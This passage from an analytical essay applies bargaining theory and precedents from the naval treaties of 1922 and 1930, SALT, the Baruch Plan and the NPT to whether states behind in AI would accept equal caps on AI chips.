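If war destroys 20% of the value, bargaining breaks down only if the rival's chance of winning rises quickly by more than 25 percentage points. A sudden jump in power is more dangerous than a gradual shift. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's in which a state makes one concession after another without ever finding it worth fighting, because each concession changes the balance only slightly.

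Powell's condition can be applied loosely to AI by treating the value lost to the extra risk of racing as the value that war destroys. If racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.4, it destroys a third of the expected value, ignoring costs. The follower should then refuse only if the cap would raise the leader's chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. If racing raises the probability of catastrophe only to 0.2, the threshold is 12.5 points.

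Whether a cap would cause such a shift depends mainly on which side starts with more chips and how much of the research AI systems do. If the leader could pull ahead under the cap, an early expiry date or regular reviews would reduce what the follower could lose.

Powell's argument fits AI imperfectly, because Powell assumes that a temporarily strong state can use force to secure its expected share before it weakens. A follower that rejects a cap secures nothing and is still behind in methods. It might also fall behind faster in a race than under the cap.

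A delay can be worth something to the follower even if it ends in a race. Suppose the follower would win 40% of control in a race today, with a danger of 0.4. If safety research during the agreement cut the danger of a later race to 0.2, the follower would do as well with only 24% of control, provided the costs were equal. An expected collapse is therefore a reason to refuse only if the harm to the follower's position would outweigh the benefit of a safer race.

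### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the difficulty of inspection usually keeps states from agreeing to limit arms, even though arming is expensive. An inspector must see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals too much to be safe, the states cannot agree.

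In their model, if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state sees a violation at once and can respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement. It therefore loses nothing by signing, and both sides save money until a violation occurs.

To check that Iraq had abandoned its weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons to hide.

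A weak state may also want to hide its weakness. Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. A follower in AI might similarly refuse inspections that would show how far behind it is, and the leader could mistake this for a plan to cheat. The leader would worry more about revealing its methods.

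Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out the civilian value of what a treaty limits. They note that between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on armies and air forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have badly damaged their economies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the same dilemma for technology in general, where governments want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. AI chips have many civilian uses, so a follower that could safely verify a cap might still refuse it because it expects to lose too much economic growth.

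States may also delay a deal that would benefit them to get better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's desire for the best position. The longer a cap will last, the more each side stands to gain from holding out for a better share. A state that is behind but expects to be stronger in two years may wait, even if it prefers today's offer to a permanent race.

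### The same test for the leader

The leader must also do better under the cap than it would by racing. If both states expect the leader to win 80% of control in a race with a danger of 0.2, the leader would accept any deal that left the follower with no more than about 48%. At a danger of 0.4, it would let the follower have as much as 72%. If racing carries no extra danger or cost, the two states could agree only on the division they already expect from a race, because any other division would leave one of them worse off.

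The leader may want more than the smallest share of control it would accept, but a larger share could make the agreement less stable. Gan's main example gives each state half of the control. If the leader has 60% instead, both under the deal and in a race, the last month in which cooperation can hold falls from 18.9 to 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from complying and more to gain from a successful breakout.

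The leader faces a commitment problem too, because a follower that gains chips under the cap cannot reliably promise not to use them to demand more later. Fearon notes that a rising state can reduce this kind of fear by giving up some of its new sources of strength. For this reason, a state that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains.

The leader might consider attacking before the follower catches up. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and wondered whether his government would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. The follower could also have a motive to attack if it thought the leader was about to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory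 to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. If both governments take that risk seriously, they should value an agreement more.

The leading state may have reasons to sign besides reducing danger. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. An American government could accept equal chip caps because it expected its better algorithms to matter more, while a Chinese government accepted them because it expected to gain hardware. Both could be right if each compares the cap with the race it would otherwise face.

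### Status and domestic politics

A government may refuse a deal it would benefit from because accepting second place would be humiliating. Suppose the follower would have 30% of control under a deal and expects 40% from a race with a danger of 0.2. In this example, the deal is worth 0.5 more than the race, which is half the value assigned to survival. A government that valued its status at more than that would refuse the deal.

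A state may also care about status for practical reasons. Fearon argues that governments sometimes fight because a concession would make them look weak in later disputes, and that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subjugate. Similarly, a follower might reject an AI agreement to avoid inviting demands over trade or territory. An equal cap has an advantage here because its terms do not openly rank the two states. A follower that asked for more chips to make up for weaker methods would be publicly admitting that it was behind.

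Domestic politics matters because the people who decide may not receive the national gain. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power prefers war to a better settlement if winning makes it more likely to keep power. The other faction would promise to compensate it, but could break the promise after taking power.

The same can happen with a cap. In the status example, the deal is worth 1.78 to the country and the race 1.28. Suppose the government values either outcome only if it stays in office, and has an 80% chance of staying if it refuses the deal. It will refuse whenever signing would reduce that chance below about 58%, even though the country would gain from the deal. Companies and officials who depend on spending for the race could also press the government to refuse.

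Coe and Vaynman think scholars give domestic politics too much weight. In their view, hawks can block agreements mainly because safe inspections are not thorough enough to satisfy them. That may explain opponents who fear cheating, but not those who would lose money or power even from a perfectly verified deal. One of Coe and Vaynman's own examples suggests that such interests matter. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting missile inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country, and overruled it.

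## What did limits on warships and missiles do for the side that was behind?

Two arms agreements capped the weapons of rivals of unequal strength. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain. In 1972 SALT I, the first Soviet-American agreement on long-range nuclear missiles, allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which led in missile technology. In both cases the rivals kept competing in whatever the agreement did not limit.

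### The bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building, scrap many of their ships and accept fixed shares of what remained. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) sets ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

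The shares followed existing fleets fairly closely, but the powers disagreed about how to measure those fleets. According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. The American measure also gave credit for unfinished ships, and the United States had the largest programme under way. Negotiators over chips would face the same choice between counting each side's installed chips and counting those it has on order.

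Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage. According to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack had to be at least 50% stronger than the defending fleet. A defender with just over two thirds of the attacker's strength would therefore be safe, and the navy settled on 70%. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at that ratio and 1.67 times as strong at 60%, so by this rule an American attack would succeed only at 60%. American planners used much the same rule, so they insisted on 60%. The dispute was over 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

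The American negotiators knew how much Japan would concede because a code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams. In one sent on 28 November, the government in Tokyo told its delegates to fall back to 65% if they had to, and then to 60% if they could get a freeze on Pacific defences in return. Hughes therefore had little reason to offer more than 60%.

Japan did get the freeze. Article XIX barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications, or improving existing ones, on most of their Pacific islands. It covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's home islands. John Maurer points out in his chapter in the same volume that neither Washington nor London wanted to pay for strong bases in the western Pacific, so they gave up little by agreeing. The freeze helped Japan a great deal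 because an American fleet would now have to fight far from any well-equipped port. Japan had wanted 70% to defeat a fleet near its own waters, and the freeze made it harder for that fleet to get there.

Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a nearly finished battleship that Hughes had meant to scrap. To offset it, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

### Why one admiral accepted and another objected

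Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his own naval experts to accept 60%. He was the architect of the "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but he had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. According to Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022), he thought there was no chance of building the fleet by the time the American invitation arrived. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* lists the reduction of the American fleet as one of his reasons for signing. He was comparing the offer with an arms race that Japan would lose and could not afford. He also thought that avoiding war with America was the most important part of national defence, and that American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than a few points on the ratio.

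Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation, also started from American industrial strength but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States could manage with a smaller fleet in peacetime because its factories could switch to warships once fighting began, while Japan, which lacked that capacity, needed a large fleet ready on the first day. He also held that a sovereign state had a right to parity, and that Japan had already conceded as much as it could by asking for only 70%. On the day Japan accepted 60%, a witness saw him in tears, shouting that for him the war with America had begun.

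Japan's dispute over a 60% or 70% ratio is a poor precedent for the objection to equal chip caps, because Japan was protesting against an unequal limit. The objection to equal caps is that they still leave the state with better algorithms ahead. Japan could ask for a larger figure, but a state with worse algorithms already has the same allowance as its rival, so it has to ask for special treatment and explain why it needs it.

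Katō Kanji's strategic argument comes much closer. He argued that even with an equal number of ships, the United States would have far more industry for building new ones. In the mid-1920s, a navy committee that reflected his views applied this reasoning to cruisers and submarines. Because the United States could build such vessels quickly and in large numbers once war broke out, the committee thought Japan was justified in asking for parity, though it was prepared to settle for 80%. Like a follower worried about breakout, the committee cared less about the balance at signing than about how fast the other side could build after the agreement failed.

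### Parity as an insult

Formally equal limits can also offend a state. France regarded itself as the second-largest colonial power and resented receiving the same ceiling as Italy. It had asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what Hughes offered. The treaty at first let it keep about 21% more tonnage than Italy. Hughes pressed Prime Minister Aristide Briand to accept the ceiling, hinting at France's debts to America, and Briand agreed on condition that no ratio applied to smaller ships.

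France gave up less than it seemed to. Joel Blatt shows in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer that the French navy had already given battleships low priority, and that the navy minister said privately he would not spend a centime on building the tonnage France had just been allotted. France wanted control of the western Mediterranean, which called for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so it held out for 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. It was willing to let Italy have the same ceiling, an arrangement Blatt has called "the parity that meant superiority", because French officials expected that Italy could never afford to reach it.

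Italy wanted parity at the lowest possible level. A high common limit favors the richer of two rivals, and a low one favors the poorer, so the United States and China could disagree in the same way about how high to set a cap on chips.

### Competition moves to cruisers and quality

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and the major navies soon built cruisers up to that limit. The Japanese naval staff called these cruisers "semi-capital ships" and estimated that their guns had twice the firepower of the six-inch guns on lighter cruisers. Japan planned to use them and large submarines to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific, so that Japan's smaller line of battleships would meet a weakened enemy.

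Japan also tried to make up for its lower tonnage with skill. Katō Kanji, by then commander of the Combined Fleet, put his crews through relentless night exercises. On a moonless night in August 1927, two collisions involving four cruisers caused 120 casualties. Katō later decided that Japan had relied too heavily on training and that even 70% would not be enough.

Navies could still compete within the treaty's limits by modernising the battleships they kept. The United States and Japan did so extensively, while Britain did not. Maurer reports that by the early 1930s many American officers thought their battle fleet was superior to Britain's, although the two had equal ceilings. British officials complained that the Americans were breaking the rules on modernisation. The American and British fleets are the nearest naval parallel to two states that get different results from the same number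 of chips.

Navies also put more effort into newer types of ship. The treaty let each power convert two capital-ship hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. According to the U.S. Navy's account, the powers had mostly filled their battleship allowances but had used little of their carrier allowances. During the missile talks, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, and warned that limits on intercontinental weapons alone could have a similar effect.

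Maurer judges that the cruiser competition of the 1920s was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced, so the treaty did more than move the same race elsewhere. In the battleship race, Britain, for example, had been preparing to build as many as 12 new capital ships.

### The London treaty and Japan's exit

A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to smaller ships but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. An American admiral, Hilary Jones, told the Japanese there that if they refused a 60% ratio by treaty, the United States would use its unlimited wealth to impose it through a naval race. Japan's delegates reached a compromise with the British of 65% for cruisers and destroyers, but the navy in Tokyo rejected it.

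The naval powers reached an agreement in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, begins by suspending the construction of replacement capital ships until the end of 1936. For smaller ships, it allowed the United States and Japan the following tonnages.

| Type of ship | United States | Japan | Japan's share of the American figure |
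|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (eight-inch guns) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan had come within a quarter of a point of its 70% target overall. The United States also promised to delay three of its heavy cruisers, which would keep Japan slightly above 70% in that class until 1936. The Japanese naval staff was still furious, partly about submarines, the one category in which the two countries were equal. Japan had asked for 78,000 tons of submarines, meant to compensate for its shortage of battleships, and parity cut that figure by about a third. A follower with more chips than the leader could object to an equal cap for the same reason.

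Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the treaty through over the protests of Katō Kanji, now chief of the naval staff. A gunman shot Hamaguchi in November 1930, and he died the next year. The navy told the Emperor that it opposed extending the treaty beyond 1936, and a new navy minister later pushed out senior officers who had supported limits.

In the talks of 1934 and 1935, Japan demanded an equal cap for the largest navies. Britain and the United States refused. Both had interests in several oceans, so a Japanese fleet of equal size concentrated in one would have dominated the western Pacific. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the existing treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second London conference. The limits lapsed at the end of that year.

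The weaker state thus ended up asking for a fleet equal to America's. Because it was close to its own bases, equal fleets would have given it an immediate advantage, whereas America's industrial strength would have taken time to have an effect. Whether a state that is behind wants parity therefore depends on what other advantages each side has and how soon they take effect.

Some Japanese officers thought even the unequal terms had served their country. A navy committee reported in 1928 that the Washington treaty was on the whole advantageous to Japan, financially and strategically, because it restrained two much stronger industrial powers. Later events support this view. In July 1940, with no treaty in force, the US Congress passed a single law to enlarge the fleet by about 70%, an expansion Japan had no hope of matching.

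The bargain nonetheless failed to win over the Japanese navy. Asada traces the revolt of the 1930s directly to Katō Kanji's hostility towards the settlement of 1922. Katō Tomosaburō had imposed the settlement by personal authority, and he died in 1923. Maurer puts more weight on the Depression and on Japan's war in China, which turned Japanese politics against cooperation of any kind. Both can be right, since a navy that already felt humiliated needed little persuasion once the government wanted to expand.

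### More Soviet launchers, more American warheads

The missile talks are a closer parallel because one state clearly led in methods. By 1972 the United States was deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union was behind and had not yet tested MIRVs, but it had more missiles and was building more.

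SALT I included an Interim Agreement that essentially froze both sides' launchers at existing levels, including those under construction (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Either side could add submarine launchers, up to a limit, only by dismantling older launchers. The freeze was to last five years.

| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
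| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after replacing older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, including those on bombers | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

The Soviet Union had 38% more launchers, but the United States had more than twice as many warheads and could add more under the freeze. Three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles came to roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. Adding warheads to a fixed number of launchers is like running better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

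American officials understood this. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the deal, say that the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes and did not restrict MIRVs or a planned new submarine missile system. They also urge readers to compare the agreement with having none, rather than with an ideal one. The Soviet Union was adding launchers and the United States was not, so on that comparison Washington lost little by accepting the unequal count.

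SALT I confirmed the Soviet Union's lead in launchers and gave it time to develop its own MIRVs. The other half of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each side to 200 interceptors and later to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet Union probably needed an equal cap most in missile defence, where most observers thought the United States was technically ahead. An equal cap favoured the United States on paper, but this one was so low that neither side could defend its whole country, and better interceptors would have made little difference. The American government had its own reason to accept the cap, because Congress was unwilling to pay for the full system of 12 sites.

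If a technology is useful only in large quantities, a low equal cap can thus make a lead in methods nearly worthless. AI may not be such a technology, because a good model can be copied and a few thousand chips can already do a lot.

### How the American lead eroded

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the launcher figures. He feared that the Soviet Union would master MIRVs while keeping its larger force, and then lead in both numbers and payload. His amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to below the Soviet level. Congress passed it as part of the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973 reprint), which became law on 30 September 1972.

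In Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs (multiple warheads that can be aimed at separate targets). The Soviet Union dropped its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe, and the United States let it keep about 300 very large missiles of a type the United States did not have.

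By then the technical lead was shrinking. The United States had deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. When the two governments exchanged data for the SALT II treaty in June 1979, the Soviet Union listed 752 missiles with MIRVs and the United States 1,046. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles with MIRVs, 608 to 550.

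Soviet land-based missiles were also larger, which now mattered more. The 308 biggest could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all, while the entire American land-based force of 1,054 missiles carried about 2,150. The United States had counted on MIRVs to make up for having fewer missiles, but they ended up multiplying the advantage of the side with heavier ones. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the implications of a world with MIRVs when the United States could still have tried to ban them.

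The lead in technology in this bargain lasted about five years, while the extra launchers would have stayed in their silos for decades. The United States solved this problem by limiting the first agreement to five years and demanding equality in the next. If a state that was behind in AI received more chips to make up for weaker methods, the leader would likewise have reason to fear that the extra chips would outlast its advantage, and it would want the extra allowance to shrink as the gap in methods closed.

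The negotiators also stopped relying on a single count. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, has separate articles for the overall limit and for MIRVs, and a protocol on MIRV verification. The final treaty of 1979 also capped the number of warheads per missile. It never came into force, although both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

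### Is there an equivalent of tonnage for AI?

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its central claim is that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because a model's parameter count does not track its capability and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The paper also treats the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning, because Japan eventually built as it liked while the other navies had organised themselves around the limits.

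Tonnage was a rough measure of naval strength. The powers that negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 knew that a ton of new battleship was worth more than a ton of old one. The treaty promised Britain and the United States parity, but at first Britain kept 580,450 tons of capital ships and the United States 500,650. Britain got 16% more because much of its fleet was becoming obsolete, and Hughes had said that his plan took the age of the ships into account. The treaty also limited the size of each ship and the calibre of its guns, because a limit on total tonnage alone would have done little to keep fleets equal in strength. Even so, fleets of equal tonnage became unequal in fighting power as one navy modernised faster than another. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were also well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

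The proper counterpart of tonnage is a count of chips, which R Street does not discuss. Both measure hardware and can be adjusted for its quality, as a count in H100-equivalents is. Neither measures how well a crew or a research team uses that hardware. The leader's 1.7-fold edge in the earlier six-month example is similar to the twofold difference in firepower that Japanese planners saw between eight-inch and six-inch guns. States agreed to a treaty in 1922 despite its imperfect unit, but the choice of unit determined where they competed next.

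R Street's historical example is also weak evidence about verification. Japan left the naval treaty openly and gave two years' notice, so the other powers had time to respond, though they were slow to use it. The institute's second case, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, fits its argument better because laboratories are easy to hide. A ban on AI research would be hard to verify for the same reason, but a cap on chips would be easier, at least while the chips sit in large data centres.

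The stronger objection is that AI methods may change much faster than fleets did. The Washington powers expected a battleship to serve for about 20 years, so a ratio agreed in one year still meant much the same in the next. If methods improve threefold a year, the same chips can do nine times as much work after two years, and the value of a given lead can change before negotiators meet again.

SALT II shows one way to handle a quality that inspectors cannot see. Satellites could count missile silos but not see inside the missiles, so the two sides agreed that once a type of missile had been tested with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. Setting a chip-hour threshold by the best known training methods would apply the same rule to AI. But missile builders need flight tests, which the other side's sensors can observe, whereas developers can test a new algorithm inside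 a closed data centre.

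## What did states without nuclear weapons get for accepting a lower rank?

Japan in 1922 and the Soviet Union in 1972 already had the weapons they were bargaining over, but only the United States had built an atomic bomb when it proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946. Its proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have bound every country by the same rule while only the Americans knew how to make the weapon, which makes it the nearest precedent for an equal chip cap. The Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 openly divided states into two ranks, yet nearly every state in the lower rank eventually joined.

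### A common rule and one side's know-how

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear activity dangerous to world security and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would do research on atomic explosives, and Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly so that it could recognise cheating. American scientists would keep what they knew, but the authority could learn it too and hire staff from many countries.

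The Americans would have stopped making bombs, disposed of the existing ones and given the authority their full know-how only after a control system was working and punishments for violators were in place. During the talks, they would have revealed just enough for other governments to understand the proposal.

The Soviet Union would have had to give something up much earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. They call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have collected the information and then abandoned the process without losing much. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington wanted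 to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

China has similar leverage today, because outsiders can only roughly estimate how many chips smugglers have brought into the country. If a treaty began with a full declaration of chip stocks, China would lose that leverage before it received anything in return.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. According to a diplomatic cable, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, countries would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of atomic information and oversee compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto in the Council. The United States would not consider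 disarming on those terms.

Gromyko's plan would also have left a gap in know-how. After three months neither country would have had a bomb, but only the Americans would have known how to build one. Only the plan's exchange of information would have narrowed this gap.

Both sides had reason to worry about breakout. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only 12 months. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the expert study behind his plan, suggested spreading the authority's plants among countries so that none would have an advantage if the system collapsed. But until the authority had shared what the Americans knew, an equal split of plants would still have favoured the United States, just as equal chip caps favour the state with better algorithms.

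An earlier American plan offered the Soviet Union more at the start. In November 1945 the science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed that countries first share basic research, then accept inspections while they gradually exchanged more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end, but the Soviet Union would gain knowledge at each step. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version that December.

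### Why the talks failed

The negotiations would probably have failed even with a better order of steps. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Soviet documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

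Many American officials were no keener, because they wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe and expected to be its only owners for years. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies added to American distrust. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans looked dangerous to the Soviets, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would predict.

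Baruch made things worse by insisting that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, explains that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Critics such as Wallace thought the veto irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could take any action they liked, including war. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, but the abstentions of the Soviet Union and Poland in effect killed it.

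Molotov had told the UN General Assembly in October that the plan was selfish and aimed at an American monopoly. He added that nobody could lock science in a drawer. The Soviet Union soon proved him right by testing a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Bush and another science official, James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for that.

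Groves helped the Soviet Union catch up by supporting the publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Americans had made the bomb. He thought it would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. A leader in AI methods that overestimates how long its lead will last, as Groves did, has too little reason to offer the follower anything in exchange for an agreement.

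### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by the time the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The treaty, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All five qualified. China had first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the deadline. India tested in 1974 and 1998, but a test after the deadline cannot move a country into the upper rank.

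| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons or help others to make them | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully and must help to share the technology | Same right and duty |
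| V | Must offer the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply | May receive them without paying for research |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Same duty |
| VIII | Can each block any amendment | Can block one only with enough votes, or while on the board of the nuclear inspectorate |
| X | May leave with three months' notice | Same right |

The states without nuclear weapons had to meet their obligations first. A country that joined early had to begin negotiating its inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and that agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, specifies no number of weapons to be eliminated and provides for no inspector. As under the Baruch Plan, the states that were behind made commitments they could not easily delay or secretly break,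 in return for a promise of later action.

In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred most members from owning such explosives, so Article V promised them the use of the explosions at a low price that excluded development costs. No country ever received this service, but the article is still a precedent for giving states the benefits of a technology they agree not to build.

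The exit clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, would also suit AI badly. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and later tested several nuclear devices, according to the Nuclear Museum. Japan, by comparison, gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Three months may have been tolerable for a weapon that takes years to develop from scratch, but a leader in AI methods might need less than four months to break out, even without giving notice.

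### Why most states joined

Many members gave up little, because they had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. The treaty also made it easier for them to get reactors, nuclear medicine and training, because suppliers could expect inspectors to track the material.

States that could have built a bomb often gained more from their neighbours' restraint than they would have from a bomb of their own. Suppose that a bomb adds 2 units to a state's security and that each neighbour's bomb subtracts 1.5. If three states that all neighbour one another arm, each ends up at 2 − (2 × 1.5) = −1. If none of them arms, each stays at 0, so all three do better under the treaty. Each would still gain 2 by arming alone, which is why the treaty needs inspections. Distant nuclear powers have their arsenals in either case, so a state can benefit from joining even though it accepts a lower rank.

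Some states also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons and faced nuclear-armed rivals, but the United States protected both. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. According to Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), by the end of the century such protection covered North America, South America, Europe, Russia, South Korea, Japan and Australasia, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia.

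Security assurances without an alliance have a worse record. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1994 and gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory, after the United States, Britain and Russia promised in writing to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. Still, its experience makes it harder to persuade a state that is behind in AI to accept any written guarantee.

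### The complaint from India

Singh was a senior adviser to India's prime minister when he wrote his article, a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, and he had an obvious interest in justifying them. But he also states the objection of the lower-ranked states most directly, that the treaty arbitrarily divided "nuclear haves from have-nots". India had proposed a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, and Singh says that it wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all. He asks why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it works for Western countries.

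Indian officials had called the nuclear nonproliferation system "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to George Perkovich's essay *Think Again* (1998, reissued by the Nautilus Institute). Perkovich argues that nothing stirs people in politics as much as unfairness, especially in former colonies.

Singh's history suggests that security mattered to India at least as much as status. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Indian leaders then looked for international guarantees against a nuclear attack and found none. India refused to sign the NPT in 1968 and carried out its first nuclear test in 1974.

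In the three-neighbour example, China corresponds to a neighbour that is already armed and can stay armed under the treaty. If India signs and Pakistan stays unarmed, India ends up at −1.5. If India arms and Pakistan follows, as it did in 1998, India ends up at 2 − 3 = −1. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same treaty could benefit most states but be a bad deal for a country whose main rival was in the upper rank.

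India became more willing to accept limits after it tested nuclear weapons. Singh says it would stop testing, was prepared to make that promise legally binding, and would join talks on ending the production of bomb material. He also denies that the government tested to win votes, arguing that one simple device would have been enough for that.

### China before 1992

China attacked the nuclear agreements of the 1960s in similar terms, although the NPT placed it in the upper rank. In 1963 Beijing called the partial ban on nuclear tests a fraud that protected the nuclear monopoly of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It later denounced the NPT as a joint American and Soviet attempt to dominate other countries. It stayed out of the treaty for 24 years and joined in 1992, when its arsenal had long been secure.

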